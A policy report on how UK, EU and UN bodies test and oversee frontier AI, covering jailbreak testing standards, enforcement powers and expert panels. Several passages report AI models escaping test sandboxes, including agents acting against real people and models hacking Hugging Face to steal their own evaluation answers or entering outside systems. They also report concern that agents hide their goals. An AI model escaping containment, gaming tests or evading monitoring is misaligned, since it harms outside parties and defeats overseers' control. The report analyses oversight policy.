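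Anthropic reported a more striking example the same year, in which government testers had found a universal jailbreak that its standard detection missed. The company said it rebuilt part of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, rather than fixing only that jailbreak. This is close to the best result a tester without legal power can hope for.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in looking cooperative. The phrase "dozens of vulnerabilities" doesn't distinguish universal jailbreaks from minor gaps, or show how many weaknesses the companies left open at launch. Without revealing any attack, UK AISI could publish the share of serious findings that developers fixed before release. That would let Parliament see whether persuasion works, and companies that fix problems promptly would have little reason to object.

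### Advice inside government

Until the trends report came out, UK AISI mostly kept its results to government channels and the companies concerned, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This makes its influence on ministers hard to trace. The best public example of that influence came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on growing risks.

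*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee the same day that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on AI safety.

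*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Prime Minister's warning drew on conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. The letter was not the only reason for the new committee. A cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, which he suspected AI tools had enabled, had also made the subject urgent. Still, the Prime Minister publicly cited his own testers, which the White House did not do in its decision on Fable 5.

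The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government didn't say how much of that would go to UK AISI, so the sum can't be compared directly with the institute's £66 million a year.

### A code without a pass mark

In January 2025 Britain's science ministry published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, drafted with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, monitor how systems behave, and give outsiders a way to report weaknesses. The code also recommends using independent security testers.

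Most of these steps are easy to check, so the code is far more workable than a ban on jailbreaks. However, it doesn't set a minimum number of expert hours or a maximum attack success rate. A developer could run a security test in which its model's safeguards are broken in 10 minutes, record the result and still claim to have followed the principle on testing. The code is also mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, whereas someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for advice on a biological weapon may leave the system intact.

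The code has gone further than most voluntary guidance. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification in April 2025 and announced a full European standard based on it in January 2026. Buyers can now write the standard into contracts, which would make it binding on their suppliers, and certifiers can check products against it. But the standard is built on the same principles as the code, and it also sets no jailbreak threshold.

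UK AISI's part in this is unclear. The code came out 11 months before the trends report, so the published fortyfold figure can't have influenced it, though officials may have seen earlier results in private. The institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, from February 2025, address the problem more directly. Under them, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, collects evidence that they do, and plans further checks after release. The developer chooses the target, so a cautious company and a careless one could both follow the principles and end up with very different models.

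The institute has had more success in spreading its tools. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use its free evaluation software, Inspect. Governments that run the same test on the same software can compare results, though they still have to decide which result is good enough.

### The frontier AI bill

Parliament could have made that decision. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and make the institute independent of ministers. The government then postponed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration.

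More than two years after the manifesto, UK AISI still has no legal right to see a model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the government was preparing tougher AI security measures and a call for international regulation. But the statement accompanying Burnham's warning in November contained no promise of a frontier AI bill. Its main legislative commitment was to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could expose them to larger fines. As the government describes it, the bill places duties on the organisations that are attacked and wouldn't require AI developers to have better safeguards against jailbreaking.

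### Seventeen days without access

Critics have long said that a tester without powers depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. That dependence came under pressure in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that US agencies should go ahead of British ones "because they're American companies".

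Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. The institute could only acknowledge that it had no access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the restoration of access in October.

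According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the administration's reversal let American developers share models early without defying the White House. It didn't give Britain a right to early access. Companies could still refuse, and a future administration could repeat the request.

The episode supports the critics, but it also exposes a weakness in their usual remedy, a law requiring companies to submit frontier models to UK AISI before releasing them in Britain. If Parliament had already passed such a law, Anthropic would have had to choose between obeying it and granting the White House's request. It could have done both by keeping the model out of Britain, but then British users would have gone without it and the testers would have learned nothing. If the US government had used export controls, as it did over Fable 5, sharing the model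 could have been a crime. A British law would protect the institute if a company lost interest in cooperating, but not if the US government intervened.

Supporters of the present arrangement go further and argue that the institute gets its access and staff because it has no powers. A company may show a weak prototype to someone who will help repair it but hide it from someone who can fine the company. The unusually deep access that OpenAI gave fits this argument. So does the institute's ability to recruit researchers who want to do technical work and might have little interest in preparing legal cases.

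Yet the US centre has no powers either, and it has had a fraction of the money and a year without stable leadership. If a lack of powers were enough to attract people and models, the two bodies should be more alike. UK AISI's budget, computing power and backing from successive prime ministers probably explain more of its success. Companies would also still have reasons to cooperate if a law gave the institute powers, because they get free testing from specialists and can tell customers that a government has examined their product.

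Separating testing from enforcement would keep most of the advantages. Parliament could require developers to give qualified testers access before a British release and to answer serious findings in writing, and a regulator with its own technical staff could enforce these duties. UK AISI would go on testing and advising. Developers might become more guarded if findings could reach the regulator, so the law would have to specify which ones testers must pass on. Losing some openness would be a real drawback, but a smaller one than having no recourse when a company refuses.

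Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make the institute less dependent on early access to models. They suggest that it help set requirements for private firms that test AI, and that the national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. This would give Britain more testers, but they would need access to models too.

The institute has also had to show that companies can trust it with dangerous models. During one of its cyber tests, AI agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating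 dangerous capabilities* (2026). The institute deserves credit for publishing the failure, but any law that made its tests a condition of release would need a plan for weeks when it has to stop testing.

### A report that recommends nothing

The government's press release says the trends report is "not intended to make policy recommendations". Avoiding recommendations helps the institute work with companies, which might share less with testers who campaigned for particular laws. It also makes the figures easier to accept for readers who disagree about regulation. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation", and policy recommendations would have made that harder.

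But ministers could read the same test results as proof that companies are solving the problem or as proof that every safeguard fails. The press release leaned towards the first reading, referring to "huge strides". The systems are also unnamed, so a department choosing between two chatbots can learn that some are vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks, but not which ones.

The former US Office of Technology Assessment got round this by setting out options for Congress without choosing between them. UK AISI could do the same with data it already has, by showing how many of its tested systems would have passed a minimum of one, 10 or 40 expert hours, how much each level of testing would cost, and how often a repeat test would give a different verdict. Ministers would still choose the minimum, but with this information in front of them.

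The institute may soon have to go further. Burnham has asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He wants countries to agree, among other principles, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. If the standards don't include a required level of resistance to jailbreaks, someone else will have to set one. If they do, UK AISI will have proposed a rule that it can't enforce, and it may be asked to judge the results.

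## The EU AI Office: technical staff inside the enforcer

The European Union's AI Office employs people who test AI models and also enforces the law those models have to meet. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A developer that refuses to answer the office risks a fine, whereas UK AISI and the US centre depend on companies' cooperation.

### From a request for documents to a recall

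The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required the makers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. For models put on the market before August 2025, companies generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

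Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the office's powers build on each other. Under Article 91 of the Act, the office can demand documents, including a company's reports on its models. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel has sent a qualified alert, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint outside experts to do so. It can request the source code and access to the model through its programming interface. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

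This sequence suits jailbreaks well. An engineer at the office could read a company's red-teaming results, notice that the testers stopped after two hours, and ask for access to the model to continue the attack. If the safeguards then failed, the engineer's colleagues could require a fix. The Commission can also make a company's own promises legally binding and close the case. For example, a developer might promise 40 hours of attacks by outside testers before each release. That would give the office a numerical standard for that company without a new law.

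A company can contest the evidence, however. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, which let companies see the file and respond to preliminary findings before a fine. Anthropic had far less chance to defend itself when the US government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. But companies' lawyers will now use the weaknesses of jailbreak measurements as legal arguments. Success rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers, so the lawyers will ask which judge the office used.

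The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that before the office had these powers, it and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission promised a blueprint for structured access. The new powers might not have helped with Mythos, because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations.

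### A safety unit of about 40

When the Commission announced the office in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff under Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997. It still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). The office now has six units and two advisers (European Commission, *European AI Office*). The AI Safety unit deals with the most capable models, and the Regulation and Compliance unit helps with investigations and penalties. The other four work on research and robotics, innovation, health, and AI for the good of society.

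Most of the office's staff are not testers. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A month later The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people. The two figures may count different posts, and neither shows how many people test models by attacking them. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

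Some of the unit's staff are very well qualified. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and that Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. But pay and hiring rules have made it hard to fill posts. Applications to become the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until enforcement began. His job includes supporting model testing.

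At the same time, the office began supervising AI systems whose makers also built the underlying model, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office could have to divide its attention between a chatbot that fails to tell users it is a machine and a model that helps to design a weapon, although different units may handle them.

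### Outside experts write the code

The Act states companies' duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to meet them. The AI Office chose 13 outside experts to lead the drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the selection criteria as including expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk.

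Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on the code in September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The chairs held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the code. The office published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

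This arrangement let the Commission draw on specialists while it was still recruiting its own. The companies could explain which requirements were impractical, but people without a financial interest drafted the code. But the chairs left when it was finished, so the office's permanent staff have to interpret what they wrote.

One part of the code became much more specific between the third draft, in March 2025, and the final version. The draft's commitment on risk analysis had companies promise to consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of their safeguards. In the final code, they promise to test safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must also take into account whether anyone has already bypassed the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The draft's detailed measures were in separate documents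 and may already have included some of this, so comparing only the commitments could exaggerate the change. Still, the explicit promise to test matters because tests produce results that an inspector can read.

European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* describes a first draft whose principles covered measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (KPIs). In the third draft, the drafters dropped the KPIs, strengthened the reporting duties and told readers not to expect KPIs in the final code. The chairs wanted to avoid unnecessary metrics that companies could satisfy without reducing the risk. This was a reasonable worry, but a KPI would have been the obvious place to set a minimum number of expert hours.

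Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it, and Christoph notes that companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

### What the code requires on jailbreaks

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that applies to the most capable models. Its main requirement on jailbreaks, in Measure 5.1, is that safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model to remove its tendency to refuse. Companies can choose their own safeguards, such as filters, refusal training or limiting access to vetted users.

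Developers also have to take into account how they release the model. This probably makes the measure harder to meet for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can retrain it. Their developers would have to rely on other protections, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or show that the model adds little risk even without safeguards.

A company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in its own risk scenarios. A company that expects skilled attackers would struggle to defend a test that used only old public jailbreaks. The code suggests qualifications for testers, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant work, and describes at least 20 business days as enough time for testing most risks with most methods. Where appropriate, testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

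Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Few people can test frontier models well, so companies may be able to use the second exception more often than the drafters intended.

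After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal action against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, and they can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. UK AISI got comparable access from OpenAI by agreement. The code extends such access to researchers without government backing, though each company sets the criteria for choosing them.

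A company sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and may release a model only if it judges that the risks meet them, with a margin in case someone gets round the safeguards. By release day it must normally send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes all relevant test results. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for American companies, since the US government has already used export controls to restrict access to a model.

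After learning that its model was involved in an incident, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The eventual report must explain the cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

A jailbreak that has harmed nobody usually wouldn't trigger this deadline. No public evidence shows that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 caused a serious incident. Under the code, Anthropic would have had to update its report to the office if the finding had seriously weakened its case for releasing the model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so it might well have concluded that it didn't need to.

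### "Sufficiently robust"

The code requires companies to follow a process and meet a standard that has no numerical threshold. A company can tell in advance whether it has hired outside evaluators or met a deadline, but it can't be sure the office will find its safeguards robust enough. The following table shows which requirements an inspector could check from records and which would need a tester's judgement.

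| Duty | What records can show | What takes technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Make safeguards sufficiently robust | A description of each safeguard and its limits | Whether they are strong enough for this model |
| Test them against jailbreaking | Methods, results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Whether the attacks were state of the art |
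| Use outside evaluators | Who they were and what access they had, or proof of a failed search | Whether they had the skill and time to find serious weaknesses |
| Release only at acceptable risk | The company's criteria and its written justification | Whether the criteria were too lenient |
| Report serious incidents | The dates and contents of reports | Whether the company identified the real cause |

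The samples are particularly useful because an inspector who reads them could catch the kind of scoring error that Nguyen and colleagues found. Five samples may be too few, but the office can ask for more.

Under the code's rules on protecting model weights from theft, a company must consider a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. For jailbreaks, the code leaves each company to describe the attacker in its own risk scenarios, so two developers can prepare for quite different attackers. The drafters could have defined a jailbreaker similarly, for example as two experts with a week and no inside knowledge. Companies would then have known what their safeguards had to withstand, and the office could have repeated the test.

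Under Britain's voluntary cybersecurity code, a developer could release a model whose safeguards testers had broken in 10 minutes. The EU's code would require the developer of a highly capable model to argue in writing that 10 minutes was sufficient, and the AI Office could reject the argument, test the model and demand a change. If the safeguards had taken seven hours to break, the outcome would be much harder to predict, and the office has published no figure for how long is enough.

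An advantage of this vagueness is that "state of the art" can become stricter without a new text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape what people around the world expect of frontier developers, and a fixed number could have become outdated before other countries copied it. The chairs wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to issue guidance in between. Guidance would be the best place for a minimum number of expert hours, because the office could raise the number as attacks improved. A review every two years would be far too slow for this, since UK AISI's timings differed greatly between systems released only six months apart.

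### Compliance talks and the first formal requests

For the first year from August 2025, the AI Office could only receive information from companies and hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues on how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice" and says they will continue now that the formal powers apply. Talks can get a weakness fixed faster than a legal case, as UK AISI's work with OpenAI suggests. But the Commission has given no public example of a safeguard that the dialogues strengthened, so it is hard to judge what they achieved that year.

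Sources differ on when formal enforcement began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 and says the makers of the most capable models received additional questions. Press reports mostly place the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels had asked the two companies for information. The accounts are compatible if the office sent general questions to many companies in August and followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic later.

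Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The answers on external evaluation could show the office how thoroughly outsiders had tested each company's safeguards. The office hasn't published any answers or any jailbreak test of its own.

### Models that entered outside systems

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern two sets of events that became public in the summer of 2026. During a test, OpenAI models broke out of a secure environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and entered the systems of three other organisations.

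Nobody had used a jailbreak to make the models attack these organisations in either case. The cases test whether the office can get information from a company that has given too little. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). UK AISI had no power to send such requests when Anthropic withheld a model from it the previous month.

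The Commission then asked further questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these events. It generally exempts research and testing that companies do before releasing a model, and both companies were running tests. Under the code, companies should manage risks during development and isolate models in secure test environments. But a voluntary code can't extend the law it depends on, so the objection is serious.

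The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg this. The second concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved, which OpenAI released to the public that summer. If Sol was already on the EU market when it broke out, an exemption for testing before release would be a weaker defence. This dispute would matter less in a case about jailbreaks, since many people attack models after release, when the Act plainly applies.

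Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of [the attack] from a corporate blog". OpenAI has signed the code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. These reports are confidential, so Benifei could have learned of the attack from the blog even if OpenAI had reported it on time. The Commission could show whether OpenAI met the deadline by saying when it received a report, without publishing the contents.

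By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies".

### Too slow and too small?

Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving field, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The pace looks ordinary compared with the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. That law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first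 year. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic this winter, it will have moved at a similar speed. But a frontier developer may release several models in that time.

The criticism that the office lacks resources is harder to answer. In May 2026 five MEPs from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. A year earlier, the chairs of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Voss had wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These proposals count different groups of staff, but all would require several times the present number of specialists.

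In her reply to Parliament, Virkkunen gave the office's headcount and pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had offered access to Mythos. She added that from August, companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, provide access to models. The Commission also has 60 outside experts on its Scientific Panel. All of this helps, but more documents and better access to models also mean more work for the people who examine them.

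A rough calculation shows what 36 people could do. The chairs expected the strictest duties to apply to between five and 15 companies, and the code names four main risks: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Suppose three testers spent 20 business days on each risk for one model from each of 15 companies. That would take

15 × 4 × 3 × 20 = 3,600 working days,

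or about 16 people for a year at 220 days each. With two major releases per company, it would take 33 people and leave almost nobody to read reports, prepare cases or look into incidents. The chairs also warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

The office will therefore have to rely mostly on the companies' own tests. Uuk reports that an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others objects to this. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, including their evaluation results, and to use the full range of penalties. The office could begin with jailbreaks. Repeating one test a year for each of the 15 companies, on a single risk such as cyberattacks, would take about 900 working days, or four people working full time.

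## The EU Scientific Panel and other expert advisory bodies

The AI Act created a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts to advise the AI Office and warn it about dangerous models. Many of them would never apply for a job at the office. Most work in universities and serve on the panel part-time. A majority of the panel can send the office a qualified alert, which it must consider within two weeks. California and the US federal government have also sought outside advice on AI, but only California has turned much of it into law.

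### Sixty experts from 37 countries

The Commission took almost a year to set up the panel. It accepted applications from June to September 2025 but didn't announce the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). That was two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

Members serve for 24 months, and the European Commission can renew their terms. As long as suitable people apply, the panel must have between one and three members from each EU country and from each of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these 30 countries. On the Commission's list, 49 of the 60 members do, one more than the minimum, and every EU country has at least one member.

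These quotas are based on nationality and don't limit how many members can come from the same institution. The University of Cambridge lists five panel members as current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. All five have different nationalities, so the panel may be less varied in outlook than its list of countries suggests.

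The panel is very strong on jailbreaks and related attacks. It includes five researchers in this area, and few governments could hire them all. Sahar Abdelnabi and Mario Fritz helped write the 2023 paper that introduced the kind of hijacking the US centre now tests for. Maksym Andriushchenko helped create JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, and Mantas Mazeika led work on a similar set called HarmBench. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, whose leaderboard gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

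Four panel members, including Yoshua Bengio, were also among the 13 experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The AI Office can therefore ask some of the Code's drafters what they meant by phrases such as "sufficiently robust".

### How a qualified alert works

Article 90 of the AI Act gives the panel the right to raise an alert, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

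1. Members have "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough for the Act's strictest duties.
2. They start preparing an alert. They can do this at any time on their own initiative, without the AI Office's permission.
3. They collect evidence. The alert has to describe the facts, give reasons and identify a contact at the company. Members can ask for a hearing with outsiders. They can also ask the Commission to demand documents from the company, if a third of the panel supports the request and the AI Office finds it necessary and proportionate.
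4. A majority of all members votes for the alert. With every seat filled, that means 31 people.
5. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure channel. The office has two weeks to deal with it, but if it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has the answer.
6. The office either uses its enforcement powers or closes the alert. Before using them, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit, and three panel members then advise on the measures.

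The office therefore has to make a decision, but it doesn't have to act against the company. If it refuses the panel's request for documents, it must explain why. The regulation doesn't require an explanation when the office closes an alert, which is a strange omission, since 31 experts would by then have endorsed a warning.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, so a panel member who had found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons wouldn't have to show that a criminal had used it. A less serious jailbreak might not qualify. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report on Fable 5, the panel would have struggled to call that jailbreak a risk to the whole EU.

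The panel's right to act independently is limited in practice. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members who start an alert themselves apparently work unpaid. Only a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a task, can ask for a company's documents, and the Commission and the panel's secretariat control those appointments. The AI Office runs the secretariat together with the Commission's research centre. The office would probably cooperate with members who had a serious concern, but the panel may one day have to embarrass the office, so it shouldn't need the office's help to collect evidence.

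The procedure is also slow compared with the events of June 2026. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, while the office can take 28 days, two weeks to decide on a request for documents and another two to handle the alert. That excludes the company's time to reply and the panel's time to write and vote. Members who already had good evidence could skip the document request and vote remotely, but even then an alert is better suited to a weakness that will last for months than to one that needs a response within days.

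By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. The panel could still have sent one without an announcement, because the regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's non-confidential opinions and recommendations but doesn't expressly mention alerts.

### What the panel has done so far

The panel has most clearly influenced the questions that OpenAI and Anthropic must answer about their models' attacks on outside systems. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen. They discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

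Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment. This was sensible, because a company might otherwise explain only the incidents that were already public. The Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts added to what the office's staff would have asked.

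This is a good use of part-time experts. Someone who tests models for a living can spot in an afternoon what a company's answer leaves out, and the office can legally require the company to reply.

The panel has barely begun its longer projects. When it first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment, it was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Its tasks include helping to develop ways of evaluating models, so it could recommend a minimum number of expert hours, which the Code of Practice does not set. The Commission has not announced such a recommendation so far.

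The experts' time limits what the panel can do. If all 60 gave it 15 working days a year, the total of 900 days would be roughly enough to repeat one jailbreak test a year for each of 15 companies and do nothing else. The Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the panel has no laboratory, and its members have other jobs.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to the same incidents sooner. On 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bengio, who also sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the 40-expert UN body. The brief concludes that basic cybersecurity was neglected in OpenAI's case, and raises the more serious possibility that current training leads agents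 to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

The UN panel published the brief before it had finished editing, in time for a meeting of world leaders. It can warn the public quickly because it only has to produce a warning. It has no counterpart to the EU's AI Office, which can demand a company's files and fine the company if they are false. The EU panel is connected to that office, and much of its procedure exists because an alert can start a legal case.

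### Members with other interests

Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. The Commission asked applicants to meet this condition when they applied and throughout their term. The Commission's regulation is slightly looser, since it can be read as barring only those contracts that could affect a member's independence.

Some members come from organisations that test models in cooperation with the companies that make them, such as Gleave's FAR.AI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, where Charlotte Stix has also worked, and Michael Chen and Hjalmar Wijk have worked at METR, another evaluator. OpenAI and Anthropic have given such evaluators access to unreleased models. An evaluator that loses a company's goodwill may lose this access, and perhaps income.

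None of this shows that a member has broken the rules. The rules bar experts from personally having a contract with a provider, but don't expressly bar those whose employer has one. Excluding everyone whose employer has such a contract would remove many of the people who have recently tested a frontier model's safeguards, leaving the panel with fewer members who could tell a serious attack from a weak one.

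The rules deal with these ties mainly through disclosure. The declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers the previous five years of jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and seats on advisory boards. It also covers research support for the applicant's organisation, so money from an AI company should appear even if the applicant never signed the contract. Former employees of AI companies, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, also fall within the five-year period. The Commission publishes the members' declarations with their biographies, so anyone can check them when the panel gives advice about a particular company.

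The form defines a conflict of interest broadly, as anything that people could reasonably perceive as compromising a member's ability to act independently. The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, and it could keep an evaluator off a file about one of the evaluator's own clients. Conflicts are harder to handle in votes on alerts. The regulation leaves the details to the panel's rules of procedure, and an alert needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. If ten members stood aside because they had worked with the company, the alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 50.

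Alessandro Abate presents a different problem, because he is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, still includes him. The ban on working for AI providers doesn't apply, since the office isn't one. But panel members may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work, while an adviser to the office would normally be expected to follow its priorities. He could in principle vote on an alert and then advise the office on how to respond to it.

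The regulation has no specific provision for a panel member who takes a post in the AI Office, but it does cover a related case. If the Commission picks a member to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the evaluation could bias the member's current work for the panel and, if so, give that work to someone else. The Commission may have a private arrangement with Abate, or may not have updated his entry. He has one of the panel's 60 votes, and the Commission could settle most of the matter by stating on the panel's web page whether he still uses it.

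Companies are represented on the Advisory Forum, a much larger body that the Commission appointed on the same day. It has 174 members, according to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*. They come from industry, universities and civil society, and the EU's cybersecurity and fundamental rights agencies have permanent seats. The forum advises on technical standards and on problems in applying the Act, but it can't issue qualified alerts.

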